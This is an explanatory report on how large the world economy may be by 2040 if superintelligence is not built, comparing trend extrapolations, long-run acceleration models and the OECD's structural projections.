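# World economic growth to 2040 without superintelligence: what trend extrapolation predicts and how far to rely on it

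## What business as usual means for the world economy

A business-as-usual scenario, also called a baseline, is a projection that assumes no break in policy, institutions or technology. Finance ministries, pension funds and climate modellers usually start from one when they estimate how large the world economy will be in 2040. For decades this seemed safe enough, because world output had grown by about 3% a year since the 1980s. Artificial intelligence has made it less safe. Some researchers expect AI to push growth far beyond anything on record, while others expect an effect closer to that of earlier technologies. Even if nobody builds superintelligent AI by 2040, the conclusion that growth will stay normal needs its own argument, and "normal" has several meanings.

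### Measuring the world economy

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Growth in GWP is therefore "real" growth, meaning more goods and services rather than higher prices. Growth per person is roughly real growth minus population growth. It is the better guide to living standards, because if a country's output and population both rise by 2%, its people are on average no richer.

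Adding up countries' output requires a common currency, and there are two ways to convert to one. The first uses market exchange rates, the prices at which banks trade currencies. The second, purchasing power parity (PPP), converts currencies by what they buy, so a haircut in Delhi counts for about as much as the same haircut in Paris. PPP gives poorer countries a larger share of GWP. Because many of those countries grow faster than rich ones, it also gives a higher figure for world growth.

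Potential output is what an economy can produce when its workers and capital are employed at normal levels, not those of a boom or recession. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a factory produces 2% more with the same staff and machines, its TFP has risen by 2%. Economists calculate TFP as a remainder, so it includes the effects of better management and measurement errors as well as new technology.

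### The record since 1960

World output per person rose from about $3,660 in 1960 to $11,850 in 2024 in constant dollars, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. Combining this series with FRED's *Population Growth for World* gives the growth in total output. Each average below covers the period from the first year named to the last.

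| Period | Output per person, % a year | Population, % a year | Total output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 1970–1980 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 2019–2024 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The long run of 3.0% growth was a coincidence. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, population growth fell by about 0.6 percentage points while growth per person rose by about as much, so total growth barely changed. Since 2019, both population growth and growth per person have been lower than in the 2010s.

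The slowdown in the last row looks mild to someone who regards the shocks of the 2020s as bad luck, and steep to someone who thinks such shocks have become normal. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) forecast that growth would average 2.5% over the 2020s, the slowest decade since the 1960s. A year later the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, wrote of a "lost decade", which Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’*, attributes to the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine, inflation, high interest rates and a new war in the Middle East. Output per person fell by almost 4% in 2020 alone. But from 2023 to 2025, when there was no global recession, total output grew by 2.8% or 2.9% a year, only slightly below the old average.

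Average growth also depends on which years are included. The World Bank (2026) forecast 2.8% growth for 2027 and described that as 0.4 points below the average of the 2010s, which implies an average of 3.2%. The table has 3.0% because it measures growth from the 2010 level, and so leaves out the growth during 2010 itself, which was a strong rebound from the financial crisis.

### The latest figures

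The main institutions appear to disagree about growth in 2025 and 2026. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 in its October outlook, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) forecast in December that growth would be 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the following two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The World Bank's June figures are much lower, at 2.9% for 2025 and 2.5% for 2026.

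Most of that gap comes from the choice of weights. The IMF uses PPP for its headline number and the World Bank uses market exchange rates. A memorandum line in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts PPP-weighted growth at 3.5% in 2025, the same as the IMF's figure, and 2.9% in 2026. Anyone comparing a forecast for 2040 with "current growth" needs to check which measure the forecaster used, because the difference of about half a point is as large as many of the effects in dispute.

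The dip in 2026 comes largely from the war in the Middle East, which closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipping. It matters a great deal to people now but makes little difference to projections of output in 2040. If growth falls by half a point for one year and then returns to its old rate, later output is about half a percent lower, whereas losing half a point every year for fifteen years leaves it 7% lower.

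### From 2025 to 2040

A steady growth rate *g* multiplies output by (1 + *g*)^15 between 2025 and 2040. Because growth compounds, the gaps between the results widen quickly as the rate rises. The last column is based on population growth of 0.7% a year, somewhat below the 0.96% of 2024.

| Growth, % a year | GWP in 2040 (2025 = 1) | Years to double | Output per person in 2040 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
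| 2 | 1.35 | 35 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 23 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 12 | 2.16 |
| 30 | 51 | 2.6 | 46 |

The world economy has not averaged 6% growth over any decade since 1960, though single countries have. The 30% row shows the usual threshold for "explosive growth", about ten times the recent pace of the world economy. Uncertainty over whether growth will be 2% or 3% changes the forecast size of the 2040 economy by about an eighth. A forecaster who also gives real weight to 30% faces a different kind of uncertainty, and an average of ordinary and explosive growth would describe neither case.

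### Three meanings of business as usual

Business as usual may mean that the economy's growth rate stays constant. At 3% a year, GWP in 2040 is 1.56 times its 2025 level. But it isn't obvious which rate to use: 2.5%, the average since 2019, gives 1.45, and 3.4%, the World Bank's PPP forecast for 2027 and 2028, gives 1.65. Holding total growth constant as population growth slows also assumes that living standards rise at an increasing rate. If population growth stays at its 2024 rate, 3% total growth requires 2.0% per person, which is faster than in any decade since the 1960s. If population growth drops to 0.7%, it requires 2.3%.

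Official forecasters usually take "business as usual" to mean that policies stay constant. IMF staff assume in the notes to the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) that "established policies of national authorities will be maintained". Many other conditions can still change. The IMF's baseline has the Strait of Hormuz reopening in March 2027 and oil falling from about $96 a barrel to $87, according to China Daily's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026). The baseline also allows for people adapting. The IMF estimates that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points in 2026 if nobody had reacted, but producers rerouted Gulf oil and pumped more elsewhere, and the net loss was about 0.3 points.

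Under constant policies, the main change over fifteen years is in population growth. If output per person keeps growing at 1.8% a year, as in the 2010s, and population growth averages 0.7%, total growth is 2.5% a year. GWP in 2040 is then 1.45 times its 2025 level, 7% below the constant-rate projection. The OECD's long-run baseline also holds policies constant, but it uses a detailed model instead of two assumed rates.

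The last meaning of business as usual is that the present gradual slowdown continues. The best evidence for this slowdown comes from potential output, which leaves out the effects of recessions such as the one in 2020. Cormann (2025), in *Resilient growth but with increasing fragilities*, estimates that potential output per person in OECD countries is growing at 1.4% a year, down from around 2.2% in the late 1990s, a drop of about 0.3 percentage points a decade. World growth fell faster, by half a point between the 2010s and the years since 2019. If world growth starts at 2.5% in 2025 and keeps falling by half a point a decade, GWP in 2040 will be 1.37 times its 2025 level. If it starts at 2.8% and falls by 0.3 points a decade, GWP will be 1.46 times its 2025 level, nearly the same as in the constant-policy projection.

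The gap between 1.37 and 1.56 matters because the smaller economy has 12% less output from which to pay for pensions, debts and power stations. But across all of these figures, the 2040 economy is still recognisably an extension of today's, between a third and two-thirds larger. A change in how the world produces things could take it out of that range, and AI is the candidate that forecasters now take most seriously.

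### Why the absence of superintelligence does not settle the matter

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. A system good enough to do AI research helps to build a better one, which does the research faster. Skilled labour has always been scarce and slow to produce, but a company can run as many copies of software as its computers allow. If the copies could do every job, including inventing things and building more computers, the supply of workers would no longer limit output, and growth could become explosive.

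The world could reach 2040 without a superintelligent system in at least three ways, and these would have quite different consequences for growth.

AI progress could stall if money, chips or research ideas run short. The immediate effect would probably be slower growth. Both the IMF and the OECD credit the boom in AI investment with holding up the world economy in 2026, and the World Bank lists a fall in share prices, particularly those of technology companies, among the main risks to its forecast. A baseline built on recent years therefore already includes an AI boom, and a stall would remove some of that growth. But the AI tools that firms can already buy would keep spreading, which would push growth up. According to Xinhua's report on the OECD outlook, fewer than 10% of people use AI every day at work, and most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise around it. Wider and more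 intensive use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. On top of 2.5% growth, that would modestly raise the 2040 multiple, from 1.45 to between 1.49 and 1.58.

AI could also keep improving and still fall short of superintelligence. The definition is so demanding that a system could miss it by a wide margin while doing half the world's paid work as well as an ordinary employee. Output depends on how much work machines take over and how much the remaining tasks limit production. Economists call a task a weak link if it is hard to automate and limits output however productive the other tasks become. If weak links limit output strongly, growth would stay near its old rate even with very capable AI. If they are few, growth could rise far above that rate long before AI was considered superintelligent. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* illustrates how widely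 even conventional estimates vary: on optimistic assumptions, growth in the 2030s could exceed its average in the 2000s, while on less optimistic ones the gains are considerably smaller. Growth above the 2000s average would be strong by recent standards, but it could go higher still without superintelligence.

Governments could also delay superintelligence, by national law or by treaty. Growth would then depend on what they restrict. A ban on training systems above some level of capability would still let weaker systems spread through the economy, while strict limits on chips or data centres would also reduce ordinary investment. A delay in force in 2040 would be some evidence for unusual growth, unless the limits were broad enough to cover the weaker systems too. Governments are most likely to ban superintelligence, and to accept the cost of enforcing the ban, when companies seem close to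 building it, and by then the permitted AI is probably already very powerful.

Ordinary risks remain in all three cases. In the World Bank's severe scenario for 2026, a longer energy disruption sets off financial stress and world growth is only 1.3%, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with AI capability.

The inference also fails in the opposite direction. A superintelligence that arrived late in 2040 would leave that year's GWP close to the baseline, because power plants and factories take time to build and GWP counts the whole year's production. An earlier arrival could raise GWP far above the baseline. Ten years of 3% growth followed by five years at 30% would multiply output by 5, so a forecast of steady 3% growth could be right for the first ten years and still miss most of the output in 2040.

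## Extrapolating the record of past growth

Forecasts that extrapolate past growth depend on which period they extend. Income per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate for 150 years, which suggests that the world economy in 2040 will be about 50% larger than today's. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up enormously, and some curves fitted to that longer record show output becoming infinite before 2050. Growth over the last two decades has been slower than either record would suggest.

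### Two percent a year

The United States is the usual example of a frontier economy, one with the highest level of productivity. Some poorer countries grow faster by adopting technology that already exists, which economists call convergence. Growth in a frontier economy depends on new technology, so its record is the best guide to how fast new technology raises incomes. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) shows that a constant growth rate of 2% a year fits US output per person over the past 150 years remarkably well.

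The fit is looser over periods of a few decades. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) calculate that US output per person grew by 1.4% a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.2% from 1931 to 1960, 2.5% from 1961 to 1990 and 1.5% from 1991 to 2017. Extrapolating the 1991–2017 rate gives an income per person in 2040 that is 14% lower than extrapolating the 1961–1990 rate.

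Productivity growth has slowed too. TFP in US private business grew by 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and has grown by 0.6% a year since. Some economists suspect that the statistics miss free services such as web search. Jones looks at manufacturing, where output is easier to measure, and finds that TFP growth fell even more steeply, from 1.6% to 0.4% a year.

Jones also gives a reason to doubt that 2% growth is a natural constant, because all but one of its sources must eventually run out. Of the 2% growth since the 1950s, Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work and 1.3 to TFP. Most of the TFP growth came from devoting more of the economy to research (0.7 points) and from better use of talent (0.3 points). In 1960, 94% of US doctors, lawyers and managers were white men, which meant that many able people were in the wrong jobs. The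 remaining 0.3 points came from population growth, which increases the number of potential inventors and is the only source that could continue indefinitely.

If the gains from education and research effort both stopped today, growth in US income per person would fall from 2% to 0.8% a year, leaving income in 2040 16% below the old trend. That seems too pessimistic for a 15-year horizon. Education levels have nearly stopped rising, but investment in research, software and entertainment has climbed from about 1% of US output in the 1930s to more than 6%, and researchers in China and India are now adding to the ideas that everyone can use. These sources of growth may be temporary, but they have lasted seventy years and could continue until 2040.

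Productivity may never have grown exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year rather than the same percentage. If a worker's output starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% once output reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) reports that this pattern also matches professional forecasts better than exponential growth does. If growth is additive, a gentle slowdown is normal, and the weak growth of recent years needs less explanation.

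### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Growth looks very different over the longer record. The growth rates below come from the estimates of gross world product (GWP) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). They are measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), so the last figure is higher than the 3.0% average growth of world output at market exchange rates.

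| Period | GWP growth, % a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04 | 1,800 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 420 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31 | 220 |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4 | 49 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4 | 21 |

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) offers an explanation in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a hundred people use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

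Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that for most of history, better technology meant more people and not richer ones. When a new crop raised food output, families grew until income per person was back near its old level. Population therefore grew in proportion to technology, and technology grew in proportion to population. Writing *p* for population, *g* for each person's research productivity and *a* for the exponent on labour in the production function, Kremer gets:

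growth rate of *p* = *g* × *p* / (1 − *a*)

In this model, the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it stays constant. Kremer tests the equation on population estimates going back a million years and finds that each additional billion people goes with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. The intercept is close to zero, as the theory requires. Kremer also compares regions that had no contact with each other before 1500 and finds that those with more land, and so presumably more people to begin with, developed technology faster. This test is valuable because it does not depend on the shape of the world population curve.

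Roodman generalises the equation and applies it to output:

growth rate of GWP = *s* × GWP^*B*

The exponent *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2. Output therefore becomes infinite on a definite date. Roodman adds random shocks, so that the model gives a range of possible histories, and estimates *B* at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BCE. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the last. Starting from GWP in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

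*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In Hanson's preferred model, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is slowly approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each period is more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If the next jump were of similar size, output would double about every two weeks.

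Hanson's method is much less informative about when the next transition would happen. The number of doublings in past modes gives dates of 1976, 1996 and 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. A simpler version of the model, which sums four exponential curves, includes 2032 among its dates and gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson also tested the models on past data. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the four-curve version forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in Hanson's data. The preferred model forecast only a 22-fold rise. These results are respectable, but they test forecasts of growth within the industrial mode. Hanson has two or three earlier cases on which to base a forecast of a new mode's arrival.

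### Why the acceleration stopped

World growth has not risen since the 1960s. Roodman compares each year's gross world product with what the model would have predicted from the previous figure, and since 1960 the actual figures have fallen further and further short. For 2019, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7%, but actual growth was 2.9%. The median date for the predicted explosion has also moved back, from 2031 using data up to 2000 to 2047 using data up to 2019.

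The break is clearest in population. Kremer's fitted line gives population growth of 4% a year at the 2019 population of 7.6 billion, but actual growth was about 1%. In 1960, three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extended a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy, which funded Roodman's work.

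In Kremer's fuller model, incomes rise once technology improves faster than population can grow, and at high incomes people choose to have fewer children. Population growth then slows, and for plausible parameter values the economy can settle into steady growth. The acceleration therefore ends in Kremer's own account of the modern period, although economists often cite him in support of explosive growth.

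In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) describes a loop that used to speed up growth, in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Davidson dates the break to around 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Machines and technology remained in the loop, but in Davidson's view they cannot speed up growth by themselves while production still needs human workers. AI that could replace those workers might restore the loop.

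I find this account persuasive, but it leaves the steadiness of US growth partly unexplained. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income growth did not fall with it. Jones argues that a rising research effort made up for slower population growth. For example, the density of transistors on computer chips doubled every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Roodman replies that no theory of constant growth is as simple as the theory of acceleration, and that two steady centuries could be a temporary departure. That is possible, but births cannot restart the old loop by 2040, because a child born in 2026 will be 14 that year. A return to acceleration before then would therefore need a substitute for people.

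### How good the ancient data are

Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying population estimates by an income per person of $400 a year, in 1990 prices, which is a guess at subsistence. Income estimates exist for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. That assumption goes wrong at the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague, because fewer workers shared the same land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400.

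The population figures are also uncertain. One database used by climate modellers gives a possible error of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 5% for 1900. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because historians have often copied or adjusted one another's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the standard economic series relies heavily on one 1978 population atlas for the period before 1500.

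These errors are unlikely to overturn the claim that growth sped up. Growth rates of 0.04% and 3% are so far apart that even a population estimate wrong by half could not reverse their order. When Roodman reruns the model with all the figures shifted down by the full margin of error, and then up, the exponent *B* moves only between 0.49 and 0.62, and the date of the explosion between 2043 and 2050. Kremer adds that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because undercounting the population in one period makes growth in the next look too fast.

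The data are much weaker on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. In the discussion under Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman and others argue over whether a model with occasional changes in growth fits better than a continuous curve. Philippon's additive model also has jumps, with yearly productivity gains becoming larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. The distinction matters for forecasting because extrapolating a smooth curve gives a date for the explosion, whereas a history of jumps only shows that another jump is possible.

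### Eight extrapolations to 2040

The table applies eight rules to the same starting point, GWP in 2025. For rules about output per person, I add population growth of 0.7% a year.

| Rule | Inputs | GWP in 2040 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same yearly gain in dollars | $180 more output per person each year, as from 2010 to 2024 | 1.36 |
| Growth since 2019 continues | 1.6% per person | 1.41 |
| The world follows the US record | 2.0% per person | 1.49 |
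| Acceleration from today's growth rate | 2.9% growth in 2025, then *B* = 0.55 | 1.63 |
| The 1960s return | 3.1% per person | 1.76 |
| Hanson's industrial mode continues | Farming and industrial modes equal in 2020, growth moving towards a doubling every 6.3 years | 2.4 |
| Hanson's next mode starts in 2032 | 3% growth until 2032, then a doubling every 4 years | 4.9 |
| Roodman's fitted equation | *s* = 0.000147, *B* = 0.552, GWP of $85.7 trillion in 2025 (1990 prices), no random shocks | 6.5 |

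The US rule assumes that poorer countries on average neither catch up nor fall behind. Hanson's figures would be somewhat lower on the usual definition of GWP, because they use a series by the economist Bradford De Long that includes an allowance for new and better products. Roodman estimates that this allowance quadruples total output growth between 1800 and 2000, or adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Even without it, the industrial-mode rule gives growth of about 2.2% a year.

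The two rules with Roodman's exponent make growth respond to the size of the economy in the same way, but they give very different answers, 1.63 and 6.5, because they start from different growth rates. Roodman's equation gives a rate of nearly 8% for 2025, but the actual rate was 2.9%. If growth starts from the actual rate and accelerates at the historical pace, GWP in 2040 is only about 6% higher than under constant growth, and the explosion moves to the late 2080s. The long record by itself is therefore a weak argument for explosive growth by 2040, which would require the economy to jump back to a curve it left decades ago. Davidson reaches a compatible view by different reasoning, giving more weight to the recent record for near-term forecasts and more to the long record for distant ones.

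### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

Even a forecaster who is sure that growth will stay ordinary does not know the exact rate. There are two kinds of uncertainty here. Growth varies from year to year because of recessions, wars and recoveries, and the average around which it varies, called the drift, is itself uncertain. A simple model that includes both is a random walk with uncertain drift, in which each year's growth equals the drift plus an independent shock. For a forecast *h* years ahead:

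variance of log GWP = *h* × (yearly variance) + *h*² × (variance of the drift)

The yearly shocks partly cancel out because a bad year is as likely to be followed by a good year as by another bad one, so their contribution to the variance grows only in proportion to the forecast horizon *h*. An error in the drift accumulates every year, so an error of half a percentage point a year grows to about seven and a half points after fifteen years.

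Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points for the yearly shocks and 0.5 for the drift. After 15 years, the shocks contribute 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 to the variance and the drift contributes 15² × 0.5² = 56.25. The total variance is 90, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.5%. An 80% interval, which should contain the outcome four times in five, extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, or about 12%.

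| Years ahead | 80% interval, log points (roughly %) | Share of variance from the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2 | 10% |
| 5 | ±5 | 36% |
| 15 | ±12 | 63% |
| 50 | ±35 | 85% |

The 15-year interval around the US rule's 1.49 runs from 1.32 to 1.68. It includes the estimates from the four slowest rules in the table but not the other four. Most of the uncertainty at this horizon is about the drift, so better recession forecasts would not narrow the interval much. Past forecast errors are a separate check on whether intervals like this are wide enough.

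### What 113 countries add

A single country's history contains only a few separate 15-year periods, so it gives a poor estimate of the drift. To get more information, Müller and colleagues study 113 countries together, using output per person from 1900 to 2017. They first remove fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, including the business cycle. They then split each country's income into a global factor, which represents growth at the frontier and affects every country equally, and the country's gap from that factor. The global factor follows a random walk whose drift can change slowly. The gaps tend to close, but often over centuries, and countries whose incomes move together share additional factors.

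The model has more than 800 parameters, too many to estimate from the data alone. Müller and colleagues therefore use Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior judgements about plausible values. Their median forecast is that world output per person will grow by 2.05% a year over the next 50 years, close to the average answer in Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus's survey of economists. The 67% interval is 1.0% to 3.0%, so after 50 years people could be on average 1.7 to 4.4 times as rich. For the United States alone, the interval is 0.6% to 2.7%.

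Pooling the countries makes the intervals for most of them much narrower and removes some absurd forecasts. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country only from its own history, South Korea's rapid growth continues for a century and leaves its people more than six times as rich as Americans, while the Central African Republic keeps getting poorer. In the pooled model, data from other countries move both forecasts back towards the global path.

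Pooling helps much less in estimating the global factor, because there is only one world. More than a century of data from nearly the whole world economy contains almost no information about how much the drift tends to vary, so the result depends on Müller and colleagues' judgement about how much variation to assume. Halving the assumed variation narrows the 67% interval for world growth over 100 years from 1.1–3.0% to 1.5–2.9%, while raising it by half widens the interval to 0.7–3.1%.

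The model also performed unevenly when Müller and colleagues tested it on the past. Using data up to 1977, they forecast each country's position relative to the global factor. After 20 years, 57% of countries were in the bottom quarter of their forecast ranges. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better.

All these intervals rest on the assumption that future growth will vary in the ways it did in the sample. The years from 1900 to 2017 include two world wars, the Great Depression, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of East Asia, but no technology that could do most human work. The model therefore can't be used to put a meaningful probability on how such a technology would affect growth, and using a 90% interval instead of a 67% one doesn't solve this problem. Older data helps only if the next break resembles an earlier one. A forecaster in 1820 who extended the growth of the previous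 three centuries would have expected GWP of about $990 billion in 1913, in 1990 prices. It was actually $2,767 billion, and the forecaster could not have predicted the effect of steam power and railways from the earlier figures.

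## Structural projections by international institutions

International institutions usually project each country's workers, capital and technology and calculate output from those, whereas extending a growth curve requires no view of what produces the growth. These structural projections can use information that past growth rates lack, such as the number of children already born who will be working in 2040. But they still need a growth rate for technology at the frontier, which most modellers get by extending its past trend.

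### The OECD model step by step

The OECD updates its long-run scenarios every two or three years. Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, sets out the latest version, which covers 139 countries one by one and 55 more in three groups. In each country, potential output *Y* depends on employment *N*, the capital stock *K* and labour efficiency *E*, which is the model's measure of technology:

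*Y* = (*E* × *N*)^0.67 × *K*^0.33

The exponent 0.67 is labour's share of national income, and Guillemette uses the same figure for every country. If employment rises by 1% and nothing else changes, output rises by 0.67%. If capital rises by 1% as well, output rises by 1%.

To project employment, the OECD starts with the United Nations' medium projection of the population aged 15 to 74. It then projects employment rates by following each generation through its working life. If young women in a country work more than their mothers did at the same age, the projection carries that difference forward as they grow older. It also includes future increases in the retirement age that are already law.

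For capital, Guillemette assumes that investment slowly adjusts until the capital stock is 3.4 times yearly output, a historical average among advanced countries. Rearranging the production function shows why investment can't keep growth going by itself:

*Y* / *N* = *E* × (*K* / *Y*)^0.49

A country that raises its capital stock from 3.0 to 3.4 times output makes each worker about 6% more productive, but only once. After that, output per worker grows at the same rate as labour efficiency.

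Growth in labour efficiency is therefore the most important part of the model. The model assumes that technical progress adds 1% a year in every country. Countries below the US level also gain extra growth from catching up, which depends on how far behind they are and on their scores for the rule of law, economic openness and stable inflation. A country with average scores closes about 1.3% of its remaining gap each year, although a chart note in the same paper puts the figure at 1%.

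Closing 1.3% of the gap a year is slow. With the gap measured in logarithms, a country whose labour efficiency starts at a quarter of the US level gains 1.8 percentage points of growth from catching up in the first year, but reaches only 32% of the US level by 2040. The World Bank's *Global Productivity* estimates similar speeds from past data, 1.3% a year over several decades and 1.5% in the most recent decade. Even at 1.5%, halving a gap takes almost 50 years. The OECD's speeds range from zero to 2.6% and tend to be lowest in the countries with the most to gain from catching up. They average about 2% in the advanced G20 economies, 1.1% in the emerging ones and 0.7% in sub-Saharan Africa.

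Many countries have recently grown faster or slower than these rules predict. Guillemette carries the unexplained difference forward as "momentum" and lets it fade, with a half-life of about six years. Momentum is negative in most OECD countries, where productivity has slowed for reasons that economists still dispute. In sub-Saharan Africa, it cancels almost all the gains from catching up before 2050. About four-fifths of today's momentum is gone by 2040, so the baseline includes a productivity recovery in these places without any reform to cause it. This is probably the most optimistic assumption in the model. In the emerging G20 economies, momentum is positive on average, so its fading lowers growth.

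The last term subtracts climate damage, which lowers world growth in labour efficiency by about 0.1 percentage points a year up to 2050.

### The baseline to 2040

In the OECD's baseline, world potential output, using PPP weights, grows by about 2.9% a year now, 2.7% in the early 2030s, 2.1% in the early 2040s and 1.3% late in the century. Joining the first three figures with straight lines gives average growth of 2.6% a year between 2025 and 2040, which makes GWP in 2040 about 1.47 times its 2025 level.

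If growth stayed at 2.9%, the multiple would be 1.54. The slowdown therefore lowers output in 2040 by only about 4%, because most of it comes after the early 2030s. The starting rate matters more. The IMF and the World Bank both put actual growth in 2025 at 3.5% on PPP weights, 0.6 percentage points above the OECD's estimate of potential growth. The same slowdown starting from 3.5% would give a multiple of 1.60. The difference in starting rates may be partly cyclical and may partly reflect different PPP estimates, but it affects projected output in every later year.

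Slower growth in the number of potential workers accounts for roughly three-quarters of the projected slowdown in world economic growth, which totals about 1.6 percentage points over the century. Growth in the population aged 15 to 74 now adds about 1.2 points a year to world growth, but this contribution shrinks until it turns negative in the early 2080s.

Fading catch-up matters more before 2050. In the baseline, growth in output per person falls from about 2% a year now to 1.25% by 2050, then stays roughly level. The working-age share of the world's population has almost no effect on this growth rate. Guillemette, in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off*, attributes the slowdown to emerging economies, where labour efficiency grows more slowly as it approaches the frontier. World labour efficiency grows by an average of 1.3% a year to 2050. Technical progress contributes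 1.0 percentage points and catching up 0.6, while momentum subtracts 0.2 and climate damage 0.1.

The OECD's definition of working age understates ageing, because it counts a 70-year-old as a potential worker. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, measure the effect of demographic change more directly. They run their model twice, once with the UN's population projections and once with each country's population and age structure held constant from 2024. Demographic change cuts average growth in output per person between 2025 and 2050 from 2.1% to 1.05% a year in Japan, from 1.6% to 1.1% in western Europe and from 3.1% to 2.7% in China. It reduces growth by less than 0.2 percentage points in the United States and slightly raises it in sub-Saharan Africa, where more of the population reaches working age.

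### China, India and sub-Saharan Africa

China contributes about 0.9 of today's 2.9 percentage points of world growth, almost a third. In the OECD baseline, its contribution falls to zero by the late 2050s, but China remains the largest economy at PPP until India passes it in the mid-2060s. East Asia and the Pacific's share of world output rises until the early 2030s and then slowly declines, while sub-Saharan Africa's grows from 3% today to about 13% in 2100.

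The table gives a rough calculation of what this means for 2040. For the three countries, it combines the per-person growth rates from the OECD's 2023 scenarios with population growth of 0.7% a year in India, 0.4% in the United States and −0.4% in China. For sub-Saharan Africa, it assumes that the region's share rises at a constant percentage rate up to 2100.

| Share of GWP at PPP | 2025 | 2040 |
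|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 19% |
| United States | 15% | 13% |
| India | 8% | 11% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3% | 4% |

China's share hardly changes, because its growth drops to about the world average. Sub-Saharan Africa's gain by 2040 may be smaller than the table suggests, since negative momentum slows the region's growth most in the early years. India gains the most and is close to overtaking the United States. This is consistent with the 2025 scenarios, in which, according to Business Today's *India could surpass US, China to become world’s largest economy by century-end* (2026), the United States falls to third place in the 2040s.

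These rankings have shifted between editions. Bloomberg's *World Growth to Decelerate as China Cools, OECD Projection Shows* (2018) reported that the OECD's 2018 scenarios projected that India would pass the United States in 2037 and that China's economy would be 77% larger than America's in 2040. The shares in the table make China's economy only about 50% larger. Business Recorder's *OECD sees long-term growth prospects almost halving in major economies* reported that in the 2023 edition, China remains the largest economy to 2060, but India contributes more than China to world growth by the late 2030s.

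Much of this movement comes from changes to the model rather than events in the countries themselves. In the 2025 update, Guillemette cut projected labour efficiency growth for Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, India and Mexico, mainly because the new formula for the speed of catch-up gives more weight to their weak institutions. The difference between the two editions is therefore weak evidence that India's prospects have worsened. The economist Bert Hofman, as reported by Business Today, adds that China could grow faster than the catch-up rule predicts if it applied AI and robots faster than India and the United States do.

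### Where other projections agree

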